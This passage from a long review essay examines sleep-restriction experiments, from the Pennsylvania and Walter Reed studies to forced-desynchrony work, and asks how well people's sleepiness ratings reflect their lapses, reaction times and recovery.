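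The fit looks worse when actual sleep is used instead of time in bed. With the recorded 3.9, 5.5 and 6.7 hours of sleep, the total excess becomes about 60, 38 and 20 hours. The six-hour group's total is now midway between those for one and two missed nights. The eight-hour group's is most of the total for one missed night, although its lapses hardly rose. The fitted model could accommodate such discrepancies because it gave each participant a separate limit.

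Those individual limits varied widely. Soon gives a standard deviation of 3.58 hours around the average of 15.84. Subtracting that average from 24 gives the often-quoted sleep need of 8.16 hours, and the range within one standard deviation of it is 4.6 to 11.7 hours. The estimate of the spread is uncertain, but it makes 8.16 hours nearly useless as advice to a particular person.

Soon also reports that people's estimated limits closely matched the hours they usually stayed awake, with an average difference of 0.1 hours. This is weaker support than it looks, because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the average. The standard error of that average was half an hour, which with 24 people in the comparison implies that individual differences had a standard deviation of about two and a half hours.

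People who had slept longer before the study tended to deteriorate faster, with a correlation of 0.29. The reported P value of 0.048 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.10. This evidence is too weak to tell habitual long sleepers that they are more vulnerable.

There is a further catch. On restricted nights, excess wakefulness and sleep debt are the same quantity, because 24 − 15.84 − sleep is simply 8.16 − sleep. In *Sleep debt*, Van Dongen and colleagues fitted an explicit debt model to the restriction data:

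impairment = *a* × (need × days − total sleep),

where *a* is the number of extra lapses that each lost hour costs a particular person. They got an average need of 8.2 hours and accounted for 82.6 per cent of the variance. The excess-wakefulness model accounted for 83.0 per cent. When they gave everybody the same need and the same vulnerability, the debt model's share dropped to 21.9 per cent, so most of its success came from tailoring it to each individual. Nothing in the restricted groups can favour one account over the other. The case for counting wakefulness rests entirely on the 13 people who did not sleep.

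### Czeisler's objection and the two-hour group

Charles Czeisler, another sleep researcher, called the study a milestone in an editorial in the same journal, but he criticized its new measure. The calculation assumes that four hours of sleep resets a person completely and allows nearly sixteen hours of safe wakefulness, just as eight hours would, while no sleep allows none. This leaves unclear how to treat three hours of sleep, or one, or the few seconds that overtake people who are trying to stay awake. Czeisler instead attributed the rapid damage from total deprivation to the loss of slow-wave sleep, which people sleeping four hours a night keep.

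Van Dongen and Dinges answered with new data. They had put nine people through the same schedule as the sleepless group, but with two hours in bed each night, from 2.45 to 4.45 a.m., in which they slept for 1.77 hours on average. With the full allowance of 15.84 hours, their excess should have been only 6.39 hours a day, or about 19 after three days. They performed worse than an excess of that size would predict. The allowance after two hours in bed must therefore be smaller, and Van Dongen and Dinges accepted that it probably shrinks as time in bed drops below four hours.

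They then tried scaling the 15.84-hour allowance by slow-wave sleep. The two-hour group got 0.34 hours of slow-wave sleep a night, 29 per cent of the amount in the longer-sleeping groups, which reduced its allowance to 4.59 hours. This raised its excess to 17.64 hours a day, or 53 hours after three days, and with that figure the group's lapses fit the same pattern as the other groups'.

The reply was fair, but it conceded a lot. The 29 per cent came from the sleep recordings, not the lapses, so the adjustment could have failed. But the researchers introduced it only after the unadjusted model had failed, and checked it on one group of nine. They acknowledged that it did not prove slow-wave sleep to be essential. It also moved them closer to Czeisler's explanation of why sleepless nights are so harmful. Their remaining argument was that excess wakefulness is a simpler explanation than sleep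 debt, because it requires only one mechanism for the harm done by both total deprivation and chronic restriction, rather than a different one for each.

McHill, Hull, Czeisler and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Chronic sleep curtailment, even without extended (>16-h) wakefulness, degrades human vigilance performance* (2018). They used forced desynchrony to separate short sleep from long waking, with participants living on 20-hour days. The restricted group had the equivalent of 5.6 hours in bed per 24, or about 4.7 hours in bed and 15.3 awake in each 20-hour day. Nobody in that group was scheduled to stay awake for as long as 15.84 hours at a stretch, but their performance still deteriorated.

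This contradicts the simplest version of the excess wakefulness explanation, in which the damage happens in the last hours of an overlong day. The explanation could instead count total waking hours in each 24, since the restricted group was still awake for about 18.4 of them. But counting waking hours per day is equivalent to counting sleeping hours, so the new measure would add little to the older idea of sleep debt except its way of scoring a night without sleep.

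### Who took part, and for how long

None of this changes the main result, but that result applies to a narrow set of people. All 48 were young and healthy, only 6 were women, and the sleepless group was all male. The groups were also small enough to differ by chance. The eight-hour group was younger than the six-hour group, which had also started out slightly worse at the digit symbol test.

Participants had no caffeine, alcohol, tobacco or medication during the study or the two weeks before it, which blood and urine tests confirmed. In people who sleep six hours a night in ordinary life, coffee might have reduced lapses or only made them feel better. The participants also had no work to do, and a demanding job might have either shown them their mistakes or left them no time to notice. The experimenters said they did not know whether the same decline would appear in women as in men, in habitually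 short sleepers as in long ones, or in night workers, who sleep against the body clock.

Two weeks is also a short time compared with the months or years that people spend on such schedules. Lapses were still rising on the last day, but the rise probably slows at some point. If impairment kept growing in step with excess wakefulness, six hours in bed would match two sleepless nights after about 22 days. The same calculation gives an excess of 160 hours for Webb and Agnew's volunteers, who slept 5.5 hours a night for 60 days. That would make them as impaired as people who had missed between six and seven nights in a row, yet their detections on the vigilance test fell only slightly. That study's loose controls may have hidden some of the harm, but it is difficult to believe they hid so much. Belenky and colleagues saw performance stabilize at a reduced level within a week under milder restriction.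 Twenty years after the Pennsylvania experiment, Banks, Jones and colleagues (2023), with Van Dongen and Dinges as senior authors, still described how impairment builds up as not fully understood.

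## The 2003 Walter Reed experiment and later studies of recovery

The other dose-response experiment of 2003, at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, suggested that on moderately short nights performance drops for a few days and then levels off. The researchers also tracked participants after they went back to normal nights. In the most restricted group, sleepiness ratings returned to normal but reaction times did not.

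Belenky and colleagues recruited 50 men and 16 women aged 24 to 62, all licensed to drive commercial vehicles. The experiment was half of a US Department of Transportation project. The project's summary, *Effects of Sleep Schedules on Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Performance*, describes the other half, in which long- and short-haul drivers wore activity monitors for 20 days to record how much they slept.

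### Seven nights at three, five, seven or nine hours

Participants first spent three nights with eight hours in bed, and the third day served as the baseline. For the next seven nights they had three, five, seven or nine hours in bed, depending on their group, and everyone got up at 7 a.m. They then spent three more nights with eight hours in bed. Participants took the PVT and rated themselves on the Stanford scale at 9 a.m., noon, 3 p.m. and 9 p.m., without caffeine or nicotine. They knew from the start which schedule they would follow, so their ratings may reflect what they expected as well as what they felt. The experimenters lost some reaction-time data to technical faults, which left 13 to 16 people in each group for that test.

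The table shows when each group differed significantly from its own baseline during the seven nights.

| Time in bed | PVT speed | PVT lapses | Sleepiness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Slower from day 2 | More from day 3 | Higher from day 2 |
| 5 hours | Slower from day 3 | More on days 6 and 7 | No significant change |
| 7 hours | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
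| 9 hours | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

The five-hour group's ratings did not match its performance. To count as significant, its speed score had to fall by 0.38, which for someone with an average reaction time of 250 milliseconds means slowing to about 276. Lapses had to rise by about four per ten-minute test from the rested level, and the group had reached that threshold by day 6. The fastest tenth of its responses also slowed from day 2 onwards, so the problem went beyond occasional inattention.

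The five-hour group may have felt a little sleepier than usual, even though their ratings did not change significantly. In the three-hour group, a day's rating had to differ from baseline by 0.44 of a point to be significant, and a smaller rise could easily have gone undetected in the five-hour group too. The two groups' ratings also did not differ significantly from each other on any day. The five-hour group did report less change than the Pennsylvania volunteers, whose ratings rose by about a point even with six hours in bed.

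Sleepiness ratings were low throughout. In the published graph, even the three-hour group's daily average never exceeds 3 on the seven-point scale. This may be because professional drivers are reluctant to tell researchers working for the transport department that they are sleepy, but the experiment could not test that explanation.

The drivers, too, saw each of their reaction times, roughly 400 a day, but only for half a second each. A slowing from 250 to 276 milliseconds is hard to notice when reaction times vary so much from one response to the next. The published results do not include any estimates the drivers made of their own speed, so they do not show whether anyone noticed the slowing.

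### Plateau or continuing decline

Belenky and colleagues concluded that the brain adapts to chronic sleep restriction by capping its own working capacity, which keeps performance stable at a reduced level. They suggested that changes in gene expression might be responsible, but they did not measure any. They proposed that the adaptation fails below about four hours of sleep a night, which would explain why the three-hour group kept getting worse. That threshold is close to Horne's original estimate of core sleep, but it is a guess at a point between two groups that slept 2.9 and 4.7 hours.

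In Pennsylvania, by contrast, lapses rose steadily for two weeks. Both accounts predict this for the Pennsylvania four-hour group, which slept for about 3.9 hours a night, just under the proposed threshold. The experiments conflict over the Pennsylvania six-hour group. Its members slept for about 5.5 hours, between the amounts that the five- and seven-hour groups got at Walter Reed, so by the Walter Reed account their performance should have levelled off.

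The difference may be partly statistical. The Walter Reed team compared days in pairs, and eleven days make 55 pairs, so the test had to be strict to avoid false alarms. If the five-hour group's lapses had risen steadily by two-thirds of a lapse a day, the rise would have become significant on day 6, as it did, but no two days between the third and the seventh would have differed significantly from each other. A steady rise could therefore have looked like a plateau. The Pennsylvania team fitted a curve to the whole fortnight, which is a far more sensitive way to detect a trend.

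The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for speed. The five-hour group was already significantly slower on day 3, which means it had lost at least 0.13 a day. If it had kept slowing at that rate, its score would have dropped another 0.5 by day 7, enough for the test to detect. The test found no such drop, so the slowing probably did ease off. The case for a plateau is therefore reasonable for average speed but poor for lapses, which are the main basis for the Pennsylvania finding.

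The Walter Reed restriction also lasted only half as long. A slow rise in impairment that becomes obvious over fourteen days can easily be hidden by noise over seven, especially when the restriction is milder. In the seven-hour group, speed fell significantly below baseline only on the second and third recovery days, when participants were back on eight hours. This is hard for any theory to explain and could be chance, but it looks more like a slow drift than an early drop followed by a plateau.

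The Pennsylvania volunteers were also younger, aged 21 to 38, while those at Walter Reed averaged about 40. If short sleep affects older adults less, the Walter Reed results would be flatter, but the groups were too small, and their ages too widely spread over nearly four decades, for the group averages to show whether age made a difference. The spread of speed scores in the five-hour group grew by about 40 per cent over the week, so some people must have slowed much more than others, and a flat average could combine people who were stable with people who were still declining.

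The drivers may also have arrived short of sleep. At baseline, after three nights with eight hours in bed, they fell asleep in an average of 6.3 minutes when allowed to, close to the range doctors consider abnormal. Belenky and colleagues thought some healthy people simply fall asleep easily, and cited research that had found the same. But if the drivers arrived with a sleep debt, their baseline scores were already impaired and the experiment measured only the further decline.

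Prior sleep can matter this much. In *Banking sleep*, Rupp and colleagues (2009) had 24 adults spend either their usual time or ten hours in bed each night for a week, then restricted them all to three hours a night. Guzzetti and Banks report that those who had slept longer beforehand were less impaired and recovered faster. Yet the two groups did not differ in how sleepy they felt at any stage, so their ratings did not show which people were less impaired.

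Banks, Jones and colleagues, in *Long-term influence of sleep/wake history on the dynamic neurobehavioural response* (2023), cite the Walter Reed experiment among those showing a "substantial, steady build-up" of impairment, but only its three-hour group showed this pattern. In their own experiment, 62 adults went through two rounds of five nights with four hours in bed, separated by a single night of varying length. Lapses rose almost linearly in the first round and rose less in the second. This suggests that impairment builds up at a gradually slowing rate, which could look like a steady rise in one experiment and a plateau in another.

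There is good evidence that lapses keep increasing for at least two weeks when people spend four hours in bed each night. It is still unclear whether the same happens at five to seven hours, though the Pennsylvania experiment was longer and better suited to detecting a trend. The answer affects how misleading self-ratings are. If performance does settle, people who say after ten days that they have stopped getting worse are correct, and would be wrong only if they concluded that they were back to normal.

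### Recovery after the short nights

The Walter Reed three-hour group improved sharply after its first eight-hour night, then stopped improving. Its speed was still below baseline on all three recovery days, and on the first and third it had at least four more lapses per test than before the experiment. But its sleepiness ratings were indistinguishable from baseline starting on the first recovery day. The five-hour group showed no measurable recovery.

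On the three recovery nights, participants had the same eight hours in bed as at baseline and slept no longer than they had then. Three normal nights were therefore not enough for recovery, but participants might have done better if they had been able to sleep in.

In *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction*, Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues (2010) had 142 adults spend five nights with four hours in bed, then randomly assigned them to a single recovery night of zero, two, four, six, eight or ten hours in bed. Another 17 people had ten hours in bed throughout. The longer the recovery night, the better people did, but for lapses and sleepiness ratings each extra hour helped less than the one before.

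Even the people with ten hours in bed, who slept for almost nine, still had more lapses than at baseline and felt sleepier and more fatigued. In this experiment, then, people correctly sensed that they had not fully recovered. According to Neuroscience News' *Hard to Catch Up on Sleep Loss Study Finds*, the researchers estimated that matching the rested group would take at least ten hours of actual sleep. At the same ratio of sleep to time in bed, that means more than eleven hours in bed, and the body clock makes it hard to stay asleep that long.

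The two-round experiment produced a different result for the ratings, although it used the same laboratory and nearly the same schedule. Sleepiness on the Karolinska scale was statistically back to baseline after eight, ten or twelve hours in bed, but lapses had not returned to baseline even after twelve hours.

Group size may explain why the two experiments disagree. The 2010 experiment had about 24 people per recovery dose, while the later one had 10 or 11 at each of the three longest doses. A small amount of remaining sleepiness could be statistically significant in the larger groups but go undetected in the smaller ones. The smaller groups were still large enough to detect the remaining lapses, but not any remaining sleepiness.

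Yamazaki, Antler and colleagues (2021), in *Residual, differential neurobehavioral deficits linger after multiple recovery nights*, either limited adults to four hours in bed for five nights or kept them awake for 36 hours. All 83 participants then had four recovery nights with twelve hours in bed. In the group limited to four hours, every measure returned to normal after the first recovery night except PVT lapses and response speed, which had not fully recovered after the fourth.

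Boredom with the test is unlikely to explain the poor scores late in the long laboratory stay, because the people who had stayed awake for 36 hours took the same test through the same four recovery nights, and their lapses and speed returned to normal. Their ratings of their own vigour, however, stayed low. People recovering from a sleepless night may therefore perform better than they feel, and the reverse may be true after a week of short nights.

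How long full recovery takes is unknown, because in several experiments some impairment remained when testing ended. Xin, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of chronic sleep restriction on sleep continuity, sleep structure*, kept nine people on about five hours in bed for 21 nights, and their attention had not fully recovered after nine recovery nights. The study had no comparison group that slept normally, so boredom could account for part of the deficit. During the restriction, the participants' attention got worse even though their sleep improved by the usual measures, becoming deeper and less interrupted.

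Recovery also seems to be slow outside the laboratory. In *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep deficiency and recovery periods* (2021), volunteers went about their normal lives while cutting their sleep by 30 per cent for ten days. After seven days of unrestricted sleep, only their average reaction time had fully returned to its earlier level.

Performance on the PVT may not be the last to recover. Rabat, Gomez-Merino and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, studied twelve young men over seven nights with four hours in bed and retested them as late as the thirteenth day of recovery. Sustained attention recovered faster than performance on tasks that required them to hold back a response or choose between conflicting cues. A 2017 review, *Neural Consequences of Chronic Short Sleep*, describes the opposite order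 for hand-eye coordination, which was back to normal after two recovery nights, while vigilance was still impaired after three. Probably no single test can establish that someone has recovered, and a sleepiness rating is a poor choice for this purpose.

### Going back to short nights

The second round of the two-round experiment imitated the short week that most people face after catching up on sleep at the weekend. Banks and colleagues had expected the night in the middle to matter a great deal, but it mattered only briefly. Once the four-hour nights resumed, lapses soon returned to roughly their earlier course, whether people had just spent twelve hours in bed or had not slept at all. The length of the middle night had no significant effect on how fast lapses then accumulated, and only a slight effect on their overall level.

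The groups had between 5 and 11 members and already differed in impairment before the middle night, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the longest nights. Still, the effect was surprisingly brief in the group that went without sleep, since an extra missed night should have worsened impairment from then on. Impairment evidently depended on the previous week or more of sleep, not just the latest night.

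Sleepiness ratings also climbed again in the second round, so by the middle of a second short week people would have had some warning that their performance was declining. Sleepiness is a misleading guide on the rest day itself, when they feel normal and have to decide whether they can manage another week like the last.

Guzzetti and Banks describe a preliminary experiment in which people slept for four hours on one night when fully rested, and on another after five short nights and a recovery night of 8 to 12 hours. The four-hour night after recovery impaired their attention nearly twice as much as the one when they were fully rested. People who know from experience that one short night does them little harm when rested would therefore be badly wrong to expect the same after a week of short nights and one long recovery sleep.

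Performance tests can also mislead on the rest day. *Modeling neurocognitive decline and recovery* (2017) studied people over repeated cycles of sleep loss and long recovery sleep. Their performance seemed to recover after each long sleep but deteriorated rapidly when the next period of sleep loss began. Sleepiness ratings did not reflect performance. An employer who tested staff on a Monday morning might pass people who would perform poorly by Wednesday.

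Researchers in Singapore have studied milder and more realistic schedules. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* (2025) covers 52 young adults over two simulated working weeks, each followed by eight-hour weekend nights. One group had six hours in bed every weeknight, and another alternated between eight and four before a final night of six, so both had 30 hours in bed over five nights. After each week, their sleep stages returned to normal within one or two nights. However, Asian Scientist's *Catching Up On Lost Sleep Doesn’t Help Sleep-Deprived Brains* (2024) reports the researchers' finding that neither sleeping in at weekends nor going to bed early on some weekdays fully restored performance. Normal sleep at the weekend is therefore not a reliable sign of recovery, and neither is feeling normal afterwards.

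The body may show a similar mismatch over longer periods. In *Repeating patterns of sleep restriction and recovery*, Simpson and colleagues (2016) followed 14 adults through three weeks, each with five four-hour nights and two eight-hour nights. Participants felt they were coping, but their stress responses remained activated. Simpson and colleagues suggest this may help explain why so many people keep up such a routine for years. The 2017 review makes the same suggestion about attention, since sleepiness improves more over a weekend than performance does. Both explanations are plausible, but people also sleep too little because they have jobs and children, and neither paper tested whether people would change their habits if they judged their condition more accurately.

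### Whether feeling recovered is good evidence

Feeling recovered is better evidence of actual recovery after one sleepless night than after several nights of short sleep. In the 2025 experiment *The effects of one-night sleep deprivation and one-night recovery sleep*, cyclists who had been awake for 25 hours felt sleepier and had more lapses, but both measures returned to baseline after one night's sleep. Someone who misses one night's sleep, sleeps well the next night and then feels fine is probably right about their reaction times.

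Some trace of the sleepless night may remain in the brain. *A neural signature of sleep deprivation in the human brain* (2026) describes a pattern of connections between brain regions that distinguished 47 people who had recently gone without sleep from 48 who had slept normally, even after a recovery night. Given one person from each group, the pattern could be used to identify the sleep-deprived one about 73 per cent of the time. But a difference in brain scans does not establish a difference in ability, or show that these people were wrong to feel better.

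After several nights with three or four hours in bed, feeling normal is weak evidence of recovery, because that feeling can return after one good night whether or not the lapses have gone. In three of the experiments described here, sleepiness ratings returned to baseline while lapses did not. The exception is the 2010 experiment, in which people still felt tired after ten hours in bed. A person who still feels sleepy after a long night should probably take the feeling seriously, since it is much more informative than feeling fine.

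These were again ratings of sleepiness, so they do not prove that people misjudge their recovery. But a record of how long someone has slept over the past two weeks is probably a better guide to their performance than how they feel this morning. Banks and colleagues applied an existing mathematical model, which used no ratings, to the sleep schedules in their two-round experiment, and its predictions matched the course of the lapses.

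## How time of day and individual differences change the accuracy of ratings

In the Pennsylvania experiment, the daily average of 13 people's sleepiness ratings levelled off. Outside the laboratory, a rating comes from one person at one time of day, and its accuracy varies a good deal with both.

### Separating the body clock from time awake

In an ordinary experiment, time of day and time awake change together. If everyone gets up at 7.30 a.m., a test at noon always comes four and a half hours after waking, and a test at 4 a.m. always comes after more than 20 hours awake. Short sleep complicates this further because people who sleep less are also awake for longer, and the extra hours usually fall late at night. Elizabeth Klerman, a sleep researcher, said in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital that somebody who is routinely awake for more than 18 hours a day is also sleeping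 for less than six. If such a person does badly at 2 a.m., the cause could be the time of day, the hours awake or the weeks of short sleep.

Forced desynchrony, which Nathaniel Kleitman devised, separates these causes. Participants live in a laboratory for several weeks without daylight or clocks. The experimenters keep the lights dim and impose a "day" too long or too short for the body clock to adjust to, so it runs on its own cycle of about 24.2 hours. In *Circadian regulation of slow waves in human sleep*, for example, each day lasted 28 hours, with 9 hours 20 minutes in bed, so each sleep began four hours later by clock time than the one before. Six such days take exactly a week, during which bedtime moves through all 24 hours.

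Participants wake at six different points in the body clock's cycle, so the experimenters have tests from, for example, two hours after waking at each point. They track the cycle by measuring body temperature or the hormone melatonin in the blood. They then sort the tests by point in the cycle and by hours awake, so they can examine the effect of one while holding the other constant.

Researchers can also use the method to study chronic sleep restriction by shortening the time in bed. The 28-hour day normally has one hour in bed for every two awake, equivalent to eight hours in 24. With less time in bed, participants lose sleep equally at every circadian phase. But they also sleep at biologically odd hours, as with constant jet lag, so the results probably apply better to shift workers than to office workers who stay up too late.

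### Good performance after a long sleep

Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Uncovering Residual Effects of Chronic Sleep Loss on Human Performance*, used an extreme version of this schedule. Nine people lived for three weeks on 42.85-hour days, with 10 hours in bed and nearly 33 awake. Each sleep was long, but they averaged only 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours. The comparison group was eight men from an earlier experiment with days of the same length, who spent over 14 hours in bed per cycle, or an average of eight per 24 hours.

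The table gives the restricted group's median reaction times on the PVT, in milliseconds. Before the long days began, the median was 256.

| Time since waking | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 256 | 278 | 291 |
| 30 hours | 667 | 1,954 | 2,013 |

Two hours after waking, the restricted group was no slower than the comparison group, whose median response times over the three weeks were 270, 305 and 309 milliseconds. After 30 hours awake, half of the restricted group's responses in the second and third weeks took about two seconds or longer. Long waking alone does not explain this, since the comparison group slowed by only about 30 per cent between 2 and 26 hours awake. Chronic sleep loss had increased the slowing from each further hour awake, which added 24 milliseconds to the restricted group's median in the first week and 69 in the second.

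Circadian phase made an equally large difference. The restricted group performed worst at the biological equivalent of 3 to 7 a.m. It performed well in the biological afternoon and early evening, even after many hours awake. Cohen and colleagues concluded that a long sleep and a favourable time of day can together hide a chronic sleep debt, and that people who perform well for the first hours of the day may get "a false sense of recovery".

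This seems to conflict with the recovery experiments, in which people still had extra lapses after ten or even twelve hours in bed. Using the median may partly explain the conflict, because a few long lapses in a ten-minute test barely change it. The mean and the slowest responses followed the same pattern as the median, but a study of nine people could easily have missed a modest excess of lapses in the morning.

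The false sense of recovery was an inference, since the paper included no ratings. But the participants had rated their alertness every half hour, on a line from "sleepy" to "alert" that the researchers scored from 0 to 100. Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016) later analysed these ratings in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase*. In the biological afternoon and evening, two to ten hours after waking, the restricted group had an average rating of 83 and a mean reaction time of 297 milliseconds, compared with 74 and 306 milliseconds for the comparison group. So at those hours, people who were badly short of sleep were right to feel alert. They would have been wrong only to expect to stay alert through the coming night.

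This effect appears to require the long sleep. McHill and colleagues used 20-hour days that gave participants just as little time in bed overall, but never in one long stretch. Participants performed worst during the biological night, and the body clock's daytime boost to alertness did not restore their performance.

McHill and colleagues concluded that this much restriction also impairs "self-assessment of alertness". This could mean that people's ratings became less accurate, which would be a failure of self-assessment, or that they rated themselves as less alert, which would instead show that they had noticed a change.

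The time of testing also matters on less unusual schedules. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, people who split their short sleep into several periods reacted much more slowly in the morning, but their median reaction time had returned to its starting level by late afternoon. If they had been asked at that time how they were coping, they might have accurately said they were doing well.

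### Ratings during the biological night

In *Mismatch between subjective alertness and objective performance under sleep restriction*, Zhou, Ferguson and colleagues (2012) compared ratings with performance at different circadian phases. Twenty-seven young men lived on 28-hour days. Thirteen had 9.33 hours in bed per 28-hour day and 14 had 4.67, equivalent to four hours per 24. They took the PVT and rated their alertness on a line.

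Reaction times and alertness ratings have different units, so the researchers converted both to a common scale. For each man and each measure, they divided the change from his baseline average by how much that measure had varied at baseline. For example, if a man's reaction time normally varies by 10 milliseconds and his rating by 5 points, slowing by 50 milliseconds is a change of five units, and a 15-point drop in his rating is a change of three.

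In the group with enough time in bed, performance and self-ratings changed by similar amounts. In the restricted group, performance changed more than the ratings did, and the gap was widest during the biological night. Zhou and colleagues concluded that people short of sleep are likely to underestimate their impairment, especially at night.

Part of that gap could come from the scales. A rating cannot go past the end of the line, but reaction times can keep getting longer, so severe impairment would produce a gap even in someone who judged their own impairment perfectly. The close match in the rested group shows only that the units are comparable when impairment is mild.

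The ratings from the 42.85-hour days show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Bermudez and colleagues compared the most favourable conditions with the worst. The worst were 20 to 28 hours after waking and during the biological night, which is roughly 1 to 9 a.m. for someone who normally sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the comparison group, the average rating fell from 74 to 42 while the mean reaction time rose from 306 to 571 milliseconds. In the restricted group, the rating fell from 83 to 29 and the reaction time rose from 297 to 2,614 milliseconds.

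The restricted group's ratings fell by 54 points, so its members noticed that something was wrong. But their reaction time increased almost ninefold, while the comparison group's less than doubled. When people rated themselves at 42.6 or below, the mean reaction time was 2,592 milliseconds in the restricted group and 574 in the comparison group. Some of this difference may arise because the restricted group gave more of the very lowest ratings. Even so, anyone interpreting a person's report of tiredness needs to know how that person has slept over the past few weeks.

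High ratings did not reliably indicate a test without lapses either. In the two groups together, 73 per cent of tests included at least one lapse. The figure was 92 per cent at ratings of 42.6 or below, 56 per cent at 83.4 or above, and 43 per cent at the very top of the scale, from 89.4 upwards. A test was therefore about half as likely to include a lapse when people felt fully alert as when they felt very sleepy, but lapses were still common. These figures don't mean that half of the people who felt wide awake were dangerous, because a single lapse in about a hundred responses was enough to count and rested people have lapses too.

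Bermudez and colleagues also tested how well ratings predict performance when combined with other information. The table shows how much of the variation in mean reaction time (on a logarithmic scale) each combination accounted for.

| Information used | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| Alertness rating | 53% |
| Hours awake and accumulated sleep loss | 57% |
| Hours awake, accumulated sleep loss and circadian phase | 66% |
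| All three and the alertness rating | 73% |

The rating was the best single predictor of reaction times and of scores on an addition test and the digit symbol test, for which participants got no feedback. Time awake and the amount of sleep missed together predicted performance slightly better than the rating did, but adding the rating to the schedule and the body clock improved prediction by seven percentage points.

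The largest underestimate from a prediction based on the rating alone was 13.5 seconds, in a test where the participant must have been asleep for much of the time. With all four kinds of information, the largest underestimate was 1.1 seconds. Predictions were also too optimistic for people with about 50 hours of accumulated sleep loss who had recently woken up in the biological night. Night workers are often in this position, and Bermudez and colleagues suggest that having just slept may falsely reassure them.

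A rating takes a few seconds and describes the present moment, whereas the PVT requires ten minutes of concentration. Someone may feel reasonably alert when they rate themselves but be struggling by the sixth minute of the test. Bermudez and colleagues suggest instead asking people how well they could stay alert through a ten-minute task, which is closer to asking them to estimate their performance.

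In one forced desynchrony experiment, *Neurobehavioral performance in young adults living on a 28-h day*, eleven adults lived on 28-hour days for six weeks and rated their own effort and performance. Their PVT results got worse from week to week, but they felt they were getting better at the test. They were improving on an addition test taken alongside it, and may have generalized from that. This suggests that people can misjudge even the direction of a slow change in their performance when they are improving at something else.

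### Differences between people

People who rate themselves equally sleepy can also differ greatly in performance. In *Young adults are more vulnerable to chronic sleep deficiency*, Zitting, Münch and colleagues (2018) kept 12 young and 12 older adults on 28-hour days for three weeks, with 6.5 hours in bed per 28-hour day, equivalent to 5.6 hours per 24. The two age groups gave about the same sleepiness ratings on the Karolinska scale, but the young adults had more lapses in all three weeks. This gives some support to the suspicion that the wide age range of the Walter Reed drivers flattened their results. Across both groups combined, sleepiness ratings peaked in the second week, while lapses kept rising in the third.

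Ratings and lapses both peaked in the early biological morning, a few hours after body temperature reached its lowest point. People seem fairly good at sensing when they are at their worst, but much less good at conveying how impaired they are then.

Leproult and colleagues (2003), in *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness during sleep deprivation are stable*, kept eight people awake for 27 hours on two occasions, with hourly ratings and tests. How strongly each person felt the loss of sleep was consistent across the two occasions, as was how much their performance suffered, but the people who felt it most were not necessarily those who performed worst. Bermudez and colleagues summarize the result as showing that a person's ratings and performance rose and fell at similar times, but the size of one change was unrelated to the size of the other. Several participants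 performed better than their fatigue would have suggested, so not all the errors were the dangerous kind, in which people feel more alert than their performance warrants.

"Unrelated" is a strong word for a result from eight people. In a group that small, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The performance test also lasted just four minutes, which may have been too short for some people's lapses to appear.

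In a larger experiment at Pennsylvania, published in 2004, 21 adults stayed awake for 36 hours on three occasions at least two weeks apart. They spent 12 hours a night in bed for the week before two of these sessions, and six hours a night for the week before the other. Across the two sessions that followed the 12-hour nights, stable differences between people accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in lapses and 90 per cent of the variation in sleepiness ratings.

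These differences between people outweighed the effect of recent sleep. The week of sleeping about four hours less per night raised people's later sleepiness ratings by about half a point on the nine-point Karolinska scale, while the standard deviation between people was nearly two points. If two colleagues who have both been up all night give ratings two points apart, the gap probably reflects individual differences more than how they slept last week.

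The researchers then looked at which measures tended to be badly affected in the same people. They found three clusters, or dimensions of vulnerability. One contained all the thinking tests, and another contained only the PVT. The third contained every self-report: sleepiness, fatigue, mood, effort and participants' ratings of their own performance. People apparently rated their performance largely according to how tired they felt. Those who rated their performance worse tended, if anything, to have slightly fewer lapses, but the link was too weak to interpret.

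The statistical method forces the dimensions to be uncorrelated, so their independence is not a finding. The evidence is how the measures grouped, and 21 people is a small sample for grouping 13 measures. Participants also rated their performance at the end of an hour of varied tests, so they were not judging the PVT specifically. Still, if they had been good judges of their own performance, that rating should have grouped more closely with the test results than with mood.

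In questionnaires completed before the experiment, some people described themselves as generally sleepy and as poor sleepers, and they later rated their own performance worse. These two questionnaires accounted for 69 per cent of the differences in those ratings, though the true figure is probably lower because the researchers chose the best predictors from 11 candidates. None of the candidates predicted lapses, so the self-ratings seem to partly reflect response bias.

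One participant gave the same ratings at every test in all three sessions, and the researchers excluded those ratings from the analysis. A supervisor who asks night-shift workers how they are doing cannot exclude a worker whose answers never change.

### Stability over years

Both of these experiments used total sleep deprivation and repeated it within weeks. In *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, Dennis, Wohl and colleagues (2017) extended the work to chronic restriction and much longer intervals. They studied 24 adults who had twice gone through five nights with four hours in bed, two and a half years apart on average and more than eight years apart in one case. Another 23 had twice stayed awake for 36 hours, up to nearly six years apart.

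People differed widely in how five short nights affected them. Individual averages ranged from less than one lapse or error per PVT to nearly 25, and from 1.4 to 8.8 on the Karolinska scale, which is almost its full range. These differences persisted. On a measure of stability where 1 would mean that everybody responded identically both times, lapses scored 0.83 and sleepiness ratings 0.79. Those values are for the average of a person's two sessions, which makes them higher than the equivalent values for a single session, about 0.70 and 0.66. The single-session value for lapses is close to what the Pennsylvania laboratory had found over a few weeks.

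A person's physical responses to sleep loss are also stable. Dennis and colleagues cite *Individual differences in physiologic measures are stable across repeated exposures* (Chua, Yeo and colleagues, 2014), in which each person's blink rate, eyelid closure and heart rate responded consistently to sleepless nights between 2.5 and 15 months apart.

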